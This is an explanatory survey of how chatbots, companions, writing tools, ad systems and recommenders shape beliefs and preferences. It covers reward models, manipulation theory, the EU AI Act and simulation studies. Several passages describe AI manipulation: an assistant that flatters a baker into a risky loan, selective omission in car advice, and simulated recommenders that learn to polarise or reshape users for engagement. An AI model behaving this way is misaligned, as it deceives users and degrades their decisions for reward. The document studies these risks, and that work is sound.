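# Harms from AI systems that shape human beliefs and preferences beyond recommender systems

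## AI systems that converse, write and advertise

AI systems can change what people believe and want. Someone may take a chatbot's answer about a medicine as fact, or want to buy a product after reading the chatbot's description of it. Some of these changes help people and some harm them. Much of the early research on the harms dealt with recommender systems, the software behind social media feeds and video suggestions. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers have also had to consider general chatbots, artificial companions and writing tools, which compose their own text, and the advertising that now runs beside them.

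### Recommender systems and engagement

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks existing items for each user. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of videos in a YouTube feed, products in an Amazon search and posts in an Instagram timeline. The software only directs users' attention among items that other people make.

On a social media feed the work runs in stages. The system cuts an enormous pool of posts down to a set of candidates, predicts how this particular user would react to each one, and sorts them by those predictions. It bases the predictions on how similar users treated similar posts in the past. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, describes the core of the ranking as a weighted sum of predictions about likes, comments, shares and dwell time (how long a user lingers on a post). In simplified form:

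score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + w₄ · P(long dwell)

Each P is a probability, and the platform chooses the weights w. If it raises the weight on comments, posts that start arguments will tend to rank higher. A final step may reorder the list, for example to stop one creator from filling the screen.

Engagement is the general name for clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Platforms can measure it easily, and it brings in money because more attention lets them sell more advertising. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) directly links watch time and clicks to revenue. But engagement is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behaviour in a fast-moving feed mostly reflects quick, emotional reactions, so a system that learns from clicks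 and views learns little about what the person would choose on reflection.

YouTube's history shows how hard it is to find a better stand-in. Its early recommendations relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video after seeing it offered, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Around 2011–2012 the company switched to watch time and session length. On one account, people are more likely to have found a video worthwhile if they finish it. *Agentic AI* treats this as an open question, because a video can hold people to the end and still leave them wishing they had done something else. The short-video paper compared 13 recommender systems on engagement and on "content depth", meaning how fully a video develops its information, and found that the recommended lists were about as deep as a random selection. This is evidence that the systems ignore depth,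 but it does not show whether viewers become shallower.

### How an assistant is made

An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on a large language model. It writes a new reply to every message rather than choosing one from a stored set.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns a probability to every possible token based on the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The software writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model at this stage can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because the web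 is full of lists of questions.

Post-training is everything that comes after this, and it shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers usually start by showing the model examples of good replies. Then they collect ratings: people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, many thousands of times over. No team could rate every reply the model produces during training, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a number r, and in the standard method its training fits those numbers to the formula

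P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a reply one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. The assistant then writes replies to practice messages, the reward model scores them, and training uses those scores as rewards, shifting the assistant's parameters towards whatever scored well. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the assistant drifts far from its earlier behaviour, because training can otherwise lead it to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

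The reward model therefore predicts raters' approval. If raters like confident wrong answers, it will score such answers highly.

An AI system can also do the grading by applying principles that people have written, so no person has to read each reply. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a document called a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company constructed scenarios in which someone seeks relationship advice, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well they followed the constitution.

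Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. This works for code and mathematics, but nobody has a comparable check for advice about a marriage, so the reward for that advice depends on the judgement of a person or a machine.

Text added to an assistant's input during use also affects its replies. A system prompt is text that the company running the product places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, with instructions about tone, role and limits. Conversation memory stores details from earlier chats and adds them to the model's input later, so an assistant may bring up a user's divorce or debts weeks after the user mentioned them. Companies call this tailoring personalisation. It needs no new training because it only adds text to the model's input.

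Users can rate a chatbot's reply with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the company can use those ratings in later training. On claude.ai, pressing either button also shares the conversation with Anthropic, which has used such conversations to test newer models.

Training affects everyone who uses the model, a system prompt affects everyone who uses one product, and memory affects one person. A company that wanted its assistant to favour a brand or a political position could retrain the model, but editing the system prompt would take only a few minutes.

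### The kinds of system

Assistants are the broadest kind. Companions are chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and some companies build apps for this purpose. The two kinds overlap. For example, Anthropic did not design Claude for emotional support, but it has studied conversations in which people use Claude for coaching, counselling, company or romantic roleplay.

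Writing tools complete sentences, draft emails and rewrite paragraphs. Users send the output under their own names, whereas a chatbot's replies plainly come from something other than the user. Advertising systems can use a language model to write an advertisement or to decide which one a person sees. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uses a language model to interpret the conversation and help select sponsored placements.

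The cases below are invented, but nothing in them is exotic.

| Kind of system | A belief it might shape | A want it might shape |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A patient asks whether a herbal remedy works and comes away sure that it does | An employee asks about changing careers and ends the conversation set on resigning |
| Companion | A user describes a quarrel and, after an hour of sympathy, has no doubt that her sister was to blame | A user who saw friends on Fridays starts to prefer the evening with the chatbot |
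| Writing tool | A student accepts a suggested sentence in favour of nuclear power and later finds the case for it stronger | A job applicant accepts a line about hoping to manage people and begins to hope for it |
| Advertising system | A driver reads a generated advertisement and concludes that tyres wear out sooner than they do | A cook asks for a bread recipe, sees a stand mixer and wants one |

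An experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar resembles the herbal remedy case. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes how 477 people took part in what they thought was a trial of a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared set and received false information in a more or less conversational style. Those who got the chattier version found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The experiment measured judgements of credibility after a single exchange, not whether patients would refuse treatment, but it does isolate the effect of a conversational style, which a list of search results lacks.

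### How many people use them, and for what

In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. The number of distinct people is probably lower. OpenAI's 2025 usage study counted accounts, plus browser cookies for visitors who had not logged in. A person with two accounts or two devices could therefore be counted twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. No reliable public estimate of the overlap exists, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts exactly this way. Even if a third of the total were duplicates, 800 million people would remain.

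The same 2025 study sorted messages by what the user was trying to do. According to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users asked for advice or information in 49% of messages, gave the model a task in 40%, and did neither in the 11% classed as expressive. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 49% would be more than a billion requests for advice or information.

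The best recent figures that count people rather than messages come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots and about a quarter of all adults use them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. Among adults under 30, 66% use a chatbot, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Since fewer than half use chatbots, at least one adult in ten must be reading text from a language model without using a chatbot.

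Most of this use is practical. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Thirteen percent of adults get news from them. One in ten turn to them for emotional support or advice, including one in five of those under 30. The Next Web (2026), citing the same research, reports that 4% use them for companionship. That is roughly ten million people in the United States.

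Anthropic measured how often people ask Claude for personal advice. It took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced it to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier found roughly 38,000, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% mentioned having sought help elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

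Anthropic's 6% and Pew's one in ten are not directly comparable. Pew counted people who ever use a chatbot for emotional support, while Anthropic counted conversations about any personal decision among users of one product. Anthropic also excluded requests for objective information and for opinions in general terms, so the 6% would not include a conversation in which someone asks whether a vaccine is safe, even though that person may come away with a new belief.

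### Ability, incentive and harm

None of these figures shows that anyone's mind changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show what people would have thought, or whom they would have asked, without Claude. Experiments can investigate whether a system can change what people believe or want, by how much, and for how long. They do this by comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not.

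A separate question is whether an AI system, or the company behind it, has an incentive to change people. Training can create one if replies that alter the user tend to earn higher scores. Revenue can also create one, with or without an incentive from training. Anthropic warns of AI systems that "exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue". Such an incentive can exist without anyone intending it, as long as changing the user leads to higher scores or more revenue.

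A change in a person's beliefs or preferences is harmful if it leaves that person or others worse off. The harm may lie in the result, such as a false belief about cancer, or in how the change came about, if the system bypassed the person's ability to reason.

Public debate often conflates three separate questions: whether an AI system changes what people believe or want, whether that change harms them, and whether the system's training rewards the change or its maker profits from it. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit changes what the smoker wants and leaves the smoker better off. A companion app may earn more from lonely subscribers without making any of them lonelier. An assistant that misstates a drug dose can injure a user who believes it, even if its training did not reward the error and its maker did not profit from it.

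## Belief change, preference change and manipulation

### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is a view about how the world is, and a preference ranks one thing above another. An assistant that misstates a drug dose changes what the user believes about the dose. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit may change what he wants, or only what he believes smoking does to his lungs.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call for a new science of how preferences change. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. Psychologists also distinguish preferences, which compare at least two objects, from desires, which concern only one. Values are more general and last longer. For example, someone who values independence will rank jobs, flats and friendships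 partly by how much freedom each allows.

Changing a person's belief can change what they choose without changing what they want. Suppose a commuter wants the quickest journey to work. She thinks the drive takes 40 minutes and the train 50, so she drives. An assistant tells her that roadworks have added 20 minutes to the drive, and she takes the train. She still wants the quickest journey. Now suppose the roads are clear, but after several chats with the assistant about novels, she cares more about reading on the way than about saving ten minutes. She takes the train again, this time because what she wants has changed.

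Someone who saw only her ticket could not tell which had happened. Economists infer "revealed preferences" from people's choices, but every such inference assumes something about what the person believed and how well she reasoned. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's preferences and her degree of rationality cannot both be determined from behaviour alone. Asking her is also unreliable, because people misreport what they want and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

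Belief change can also lead to preference change, because people often come to like something after they start doing it. The commuter who switched to the train because of the roadworks may grow fond of it and keep taking it after the road reopens.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a racist gut reaction may wish to be rid of it. People also care how their preferences come about. A man might be glad to pick up a love of running from a friend but furious to learn that an app had planted it. Franklin and colleagues call this second kind a "preference-change preference", though "meta-preference" can cover both. They argue that any ethics of preference change needs the idea. Many accounts of a person's real interests appeal to what she would want with full information and time to think. That standard already assumes a meta-preference for letting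 her calm, reflective self decide, yet some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments. Meta-preferences should not always take priority, since a faint wish to like opera does not automatically override a strong dislike of it.

### Forms of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence, its broadest term, into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is one kind of manipulation. Nudging, a term from behavioural science, can fall into more than one of these categories. The table applies these terms to someone who wants a friend not to fly to Lisbon.

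| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and sound reasons | Showing him a forecast of storms on Friday |
| Deception | Gets him to believe something false | Telling him that the airline has gone bankrupt |
| Manipulation without deception | Plays on a bias or an emotion to get round his judgement | Dwelling on his mother's loneliness until he feels too guilty to go |
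| Coercion | Leaves him only one option he can accept | Threatening to hurt him if he boards |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear and removes none of them | Putting the train at the top of a list of routes |

Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact. Someone who stays at home because of a threat has reasoned well about a terrible choice. Manipulation damages the reasoning. People can also deceive without lying. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can mention real, recent crashes.

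Nudges are harder to classify, because every list has to put something first. Patients may view a treatment differently when a doctor gives its survival rate instead of its death rate, even though the data are the same. El-Sayed and colleagues think that some ways of arranging options are manipulative, such as those that draw attention away from the most important facts, and that others are harmless.

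Rational persuasion and manipulation can also be hard to tell apart in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative, since grief or fear can be relevant to a decision. Even a sound argument does not count as rational persuasion if it is in jargon the listener cannot follow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which give a smoker no new information but do not seem clearly manipulative.

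The meaning of "persuasion" also varies. Carroll and colleagues use it only for influence that a person knows about and accepts. The wider sense is more convenient for discussing chatbots, because one conversation can mix good reasons with pressure.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues call it a process harm when influence bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning, and an outcome harm when the person or someone else ends up worse off.

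Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. Good arguments might persuade a babysitter to cook a nutritious meal for a child who, unknown to her, is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child falls ill even though nobody bypassed the babysitter's reasoning. By contrast, a companion chatbot might frighten a smoker into quitting with invented medical results, and he may live longer because of it. On the common philosophical view that manipulation is wrong in itself, the chatbot has still wronged him, even if the extra years outweigh the wrong.

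AI companies' content rules mostly target outcomes, such as encouragement of self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process by which an AI influences people, because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also expect manipulation to cause many of the bad outcomes, since people who cannot weigh their options properly tend to choose worse ones.

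El-Sayed and colleagues rank techniques by the risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own grasp of reality, rank highest. Human-like features, rapport and changes to the choice environment rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to someone's concerns leaves their reasoning intact. It can make other techniques more dangerous, though, since an anxious person is an easier target for scaremongering. They present the ranking as a way to set priorities and invite others to contest it. Their claim that people broadly agree about process harms is convincing for gaslighting but much less so for the smoking warnings.

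### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by features of the text a model produces. Carroll and colleagues ask how an AI system could manipulate people when nobody designed it to, and describe such cases along four axes.

**Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. Researchers can draw the training set-up as a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path such as

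system's action → user's state → system's reward

An AI system has an incentive to change its user if doing so can increase the reward it is trained on. Whether it can depends on the period over which training counts rewards. Suppose a post shown today changes the user's mood tomorrow. That change can't affect the reward if training counts only today's click, but it can if training adds up the clicks of a whole month.

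An AI system with an incentive to manipulate people may still not do so, because it may never discover the behaviour. Manipulation can also appear without an incentive, since a language model may pick up manipulative lines from novels and web pages just by learning to predict text.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this makes no claim about consciousness and does not relieve designers of responsibility. One definition they review, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish because a language model's representation of the world is hard to read from its parameters. A more practical test is to change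 the effect of an action and check whether the system adapts. For example, if flattery stopped winning approval and the system switched to making people feel guilty, that would suggest a plan.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A user may know that she is talking to a chatbot but not how the company trained it, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule can determine which kind of ignorance counts as covertness. Researchers cannot reliably find out whether a system influenced people by asking them, because the question itself encourages them to say yes.

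One definition of harm compares how a person fares with how she would have fared without the system's action. Her state before she used the system is an unsuitable baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they read the news. Her state without the system is a better baseline but still vague. For a news feed, it could mean her state with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. If she would have become more partisan without the feed, people will also disagree about whether keeping her moderate harmed her. Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing on meta-preferences, for example by asking users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, though they admit that a platform may not like the answer.

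### Four hard cases

A woman tells a therapy chatbot that her father died because she missed his last call. Over several weeks the chatbot asks what she could have known that evening, and she comes to blame herself less. Its designers wanted this, and training may well have rewarded it if relieved users gave good ratings. She came for this kind of help, so little about it is covert, and she is better off. A definition of manipulation that covered all intentional influence would include the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues find such a definition too broad, partly because it would also include software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The case would look different if the chatbot had only repeated that she was blameless until she stopped arguing, or if she had in fact ignored several calls for help, because her self-blame might then fall just as far without good reason.

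Selective honesty is more troubling. A man tells an assistant that he drives 60 miles a day and asks whether to lease or buy a car. The reply accurately lists the advantages of leasing but leaves out the mileage limit, which he will exceed. The omission is highly covert because he cannot see what is missing. A researcher could not judge incentive or intent from this reply alone. They would need many conversations to learn whether the omissions always favour leasing, and would also want to know who pays the company. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking under changes to the choice environment, in the middle of their ranking. But if the man now believes that leasing has no catch, he has also been deceived, and they rank deception at the top. Every reply leaves something out, so a more workable test is whether the missing fact would have changed his decision and whether the assistant had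 enough information to recognise that, as it did here.

Suppose a baker pastes her business plan into an AI assistant, which calls it exceptional. The model learned to give praise because the people who rated its replies during training liked it. It has an incentive to flatter her but no intent to manipulate her, since it doesn't work out how the praise will affect her. She takes the praise as a real assessment and borrows against her house. The philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, which would exclude this case. El-Sayed and colleagues require only that a reply is likely to convince, by misrepresentation or by exploiting biases, in a way that degrades the decision, and this reply fits. Carroll and colleagues worry that dropping intent altogether would include flukes, such as something a system tries once in training, but this flattery is habitual. They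 also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who counts people as manipulators if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. A company that sees the flattery in its own tests and releases the model anyway fits that description.

Finally, suppose the cook who asked for a bread recipe sees the stand mixer advertisement again, this time with a clear "sponsored" label, and buys the mixer knowing it was advertised to her. The company had an incentive to influence her and intended to. From the label, she can tell who paid, but not why the advertisement appeared at that moment. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion if the person notices it and meaningfully accepts it. Other philosophers hold that manipulation can be open, by stirring up a desire that the person recognises and judges unwise. An ordinary mixer advertisement hardly does that, but one shown at two in the morning,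 after the cook has told the chatbot that she shops when she is lonely, might do so even with a label.

### Wants that come from outside

The cook did not want a mixer when she woke up. One old argument concludes that the want is not really hers:

1. A want is a person's own only if it began with that person.
2. The advertisement produced the cook's want for a mixer.
3. So the want is not her own.
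4. Satisfying a want that is not her own does her little or no good.
5. So selling her the mixer did her little or no good.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, made a similar argument about whole economies. His opponents defended ever-rising production because people want more goods. Galbraith replied that wants are urgent only if they are "original with" the person who has them, and that production creates many of the wants it then satisfies. Production creates wants passively, when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively, through advertising. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to find him the shirts. If he raised the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, reducing the number of demons might help him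 more than buying more shirts.

Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on production. He objected to producers creating a want and then citing it as the reason to produce more, not to odd or frivolous wants as such. He concluded that nobody can assume a society is better off at a higher level of production.

Friedrich Hayek, another economist, attacked the first premise of the argument in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). Apart from food, shelter and sex, he wrote, people learn nearly everything they want from those around them. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. If learned wants counted for little, so would literature, music and painting, and teachers who give pupils a taste for poetry would be doing something suspect.

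Hayek also qualified the second premise. He argued that producers influence what people want, but no single producer determines it, because each competes with all the others and people still choose among the offers. Even someone under pressure from only one producer would soon be influenced more by the example of other consumers. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

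Hayek is right about the first premise, because a test that rules out a taste for Austen along with the desire for a mixer is too broad. His second point is empirical and depends on the consumer seeing rival influences. A private conversation with one assistant may contain few of them, and whether an assistant can determine anyone's wants has to be tested by experiment. Galbraith's objection that producers create the wants they satisfy does not provide a better test, since novelists also create the tastes they satisfy.

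Nora Ammann instead asks whether a change in values is legitimate. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is good. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate when something seriously impedes a person's ability to determine its course and to correct it. For example, someone who sets out to learn to love jazz, and could stop at any time, changes legitimately, while someone whom a cult has drugged and drilled into loving jazz does not, even though both end up with the same taste.

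This replaces the first premise with a better one, that a want is a person's own if that person could steer the process that formed it. The cook could have ignored the mixer, so her want is her own. In Ammann's example of a want that fails this test, an assistant has to guess what its user would like to eat. It can guess more accurately if it narrows the user's tastes until the answer is always a burger and fries. This can happen without malice. A reply to the essay objects that AI systems do not always gain by making people predictable, since clickbait can get a click and leave the user harder to predict. The reply also argues that the problem would remain even if every company meant well, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

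Ammann's account has gaps. Small children have little control over their upbringing, yet most people do not consider their values illegitimate for that reason. Control also comes in degrees, and a user who drifts into a new taste over months of suggestions has not chosen the change but could still have stopped it. The account does improve on rules that only forbid influence, because it also counts it as a failure when an AI system prevents a legitimate change, for instance by serving a user for years according to the preferences she had at 25.

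### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence, turns some of these distinctions into a rule with fines attached. Article 5 bans a list of practices, among them harmful manipulation. Germany's regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, gives 2 February 2025 as the date the bans took effect. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break the manipulation ban into four conditions. All of them must hold:

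1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to.

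The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

Of the axes Carroll and colleagues describe, the ban requires harm but not intent. The European Commission cites their paper when it explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, whatever its maker intended. Its example is a wellbeing chatbot that leads some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The ban would cover that chatbot if the provider had not taken proper precautions, even though the provider meant only to keep people healthy. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the manipulation need not be fully covert. A system whose manipulation is incidental falls outside the ban if its provider has taken suitable preventive measures. The maker of the baker's flattering assistant would probably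 rely on that exception.

The fourth condition, significant harm, narrows the ban most. The main harms that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting they are, how many people they affect and how vulnerable those people are. A companion app that fosters emotional dependence and leads to suicidal behaviour could qualify. A process harm such as deception could not qualify on its own, so the ban would not cover an assistant that deceives someone into a choice that turns out well or into a slightly worse phone contract. The effect on each individual must also be material, so the ban may not cover a tiny shift in the opinions of a million people. And because the text requires a decision, it seems not to cover a chatbot that turns a woman against her sister if she never acts on it.

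*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, criticised a draft of the Act that covered only subliminal techniques. It cited a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had small and statistically insignificant effects, so the draft would have banned techniques that barely work. It also argued that small influences add up, because a change in behaviour on one platform spills over into the rest of life and gradually alters what a person wants. It called for adding lost time and lost autonomy to the list of harms. It warned that companies can measure traits such as anxiety from online data and exploit them, so people can be vulnerable for reasons other than age or disability.

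Legislators accepted the point about technique. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to manipulative and deceptive techniques being added to the Act's prohibitions. The Commission's guidelines partly address the other points, since they count cumulative effects and mention messages tailored to an individual's weaknesses. However, loss of time or autonomy still does not count as a harm in its own right.

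One argument for the high threshold is that the Commission wants a narrow reading of the bans that carry the largest fines. Another is that, without a harm requirement, regulators would have to decide which charity appeals and health campaigns bypass reason, a question on which philosophers still disagree. But the threshold leaves much everyday manipulation to other rules, some of which may be coming. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports on a separate proposal against manipulative web design.

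## How conversational systems differ from recommender systems

The European Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that learns a harmful technique without anyone intending it and drives people to exhaustion. Researchers first worked out how this could happen by studying recommender systems. Their theory is alarming, but experiments on real feeds have mostly found small effects, and only part of the theory applies to a system that writes its own replies.

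### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender system learns from clicks, and its own earlier recommendations influenced many of those clicks. Suppose a man with a passing interest in chess clicks on a chess video. The system shows him more chess, his interest grows, and he clicks more often. His record now looks like that of a lifelong enthusiast. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that it is then hard to tell whether the system has learned more about its users, their tastes have changed, or it has trained them to act in ways that raise its score.

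This loop can change people even if the system gains nothing from the change. An influence incentive arises when some kinds of users bring in a higher score than others. For example, a user with mixed tastes might click on 20 of every 100 posts, while a devoted fan of one topic clicks on 50. If the system uses its first 20 posts to turn the user with mixed tastes into a devoted fan, and gets only 2 clicks from those posts, the remaining 80 bring in 40, for a total of 42 clicks instead of 20.

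Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news service can cause such a shift by changing what its readers like, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake in time and so prevents the crashes it predicted.

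Their experiments showed that designers can bring out such an incentive by accident. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, much as a recommender might give up some clicks now to make a user click more later. The designers counted only the current round, so the program should have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then kept the reward for each choice the same but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate collected the later rewards, so they scored better and spread.

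Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which readers grow more interested in whatever the top article covers and come back more often if it suits them. Population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks, but it also shifted readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. Typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each copy of the system between separate groups of users, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. They assumed that readers would change in these ways, so the simulation shows what training can do with such readers but not whether real readers are like that.

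### Strategies in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether a recommender could learn what looks like a deliberate strategy for changing users' opinions. Their causal diagram includes a path in which recommendations affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. Designers can't easily remove this path, because opinions affect clicks in ways the system's records don't capture. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about university politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about the national government. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if its recommendation differs from the one it would have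 learned to make if posts didn't affect users' opinions.

They then simulated a system that shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The system used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each choice will eventually bring.

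For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. After that it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrist users, whom no article could polarise.

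A much cruder rule, which tried sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. In this simple simulation, a company could therefore have given up the manipulation and lost little reward. The manipulative strategy also depends on the assumption that seeing opposing views makes people hold their own more strongly. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this assumption from research on social media, but later field experiments give it mixed support.

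Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how the same users' preferences would change under a new system. They then scored the chosen items against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at that moment, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a feed of random items. A system that has greatly changed its users' preferences will score well against the first set and badly against the other two.

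The users in this test were also simulated, and they became more predictable if the system changed their preferences in certain ways. The table gives the average results for three of the recommenders.

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
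| Trained on the sum of all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but it also changed users' preferences so much that the items they now chose would have had no value to them before. Adding the other two scores to the reward largely fixed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would accept it voluntarily.

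Ashton and Franklin support penalising the wrong kinds of preference change but object to using a random feed to define the right kinds. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, and a system that taught him to enjoy them could be penalised for a change he would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safe changes excludes many harmless ones. They also chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

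### Experiments on real feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an early experiment on mood that altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of the friends' posts with positive words from one group, and some with negative words from another. It also hid posts at random from two control groups.

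People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand they wrote. Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by 0.07 percentage points. Both effects were 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The software only counted words, so it is unclear how far anyone's mood changed. The users had not specifically agreed to take part, and the journal's editor, Inder Verma, later published an expression of concern about consent.

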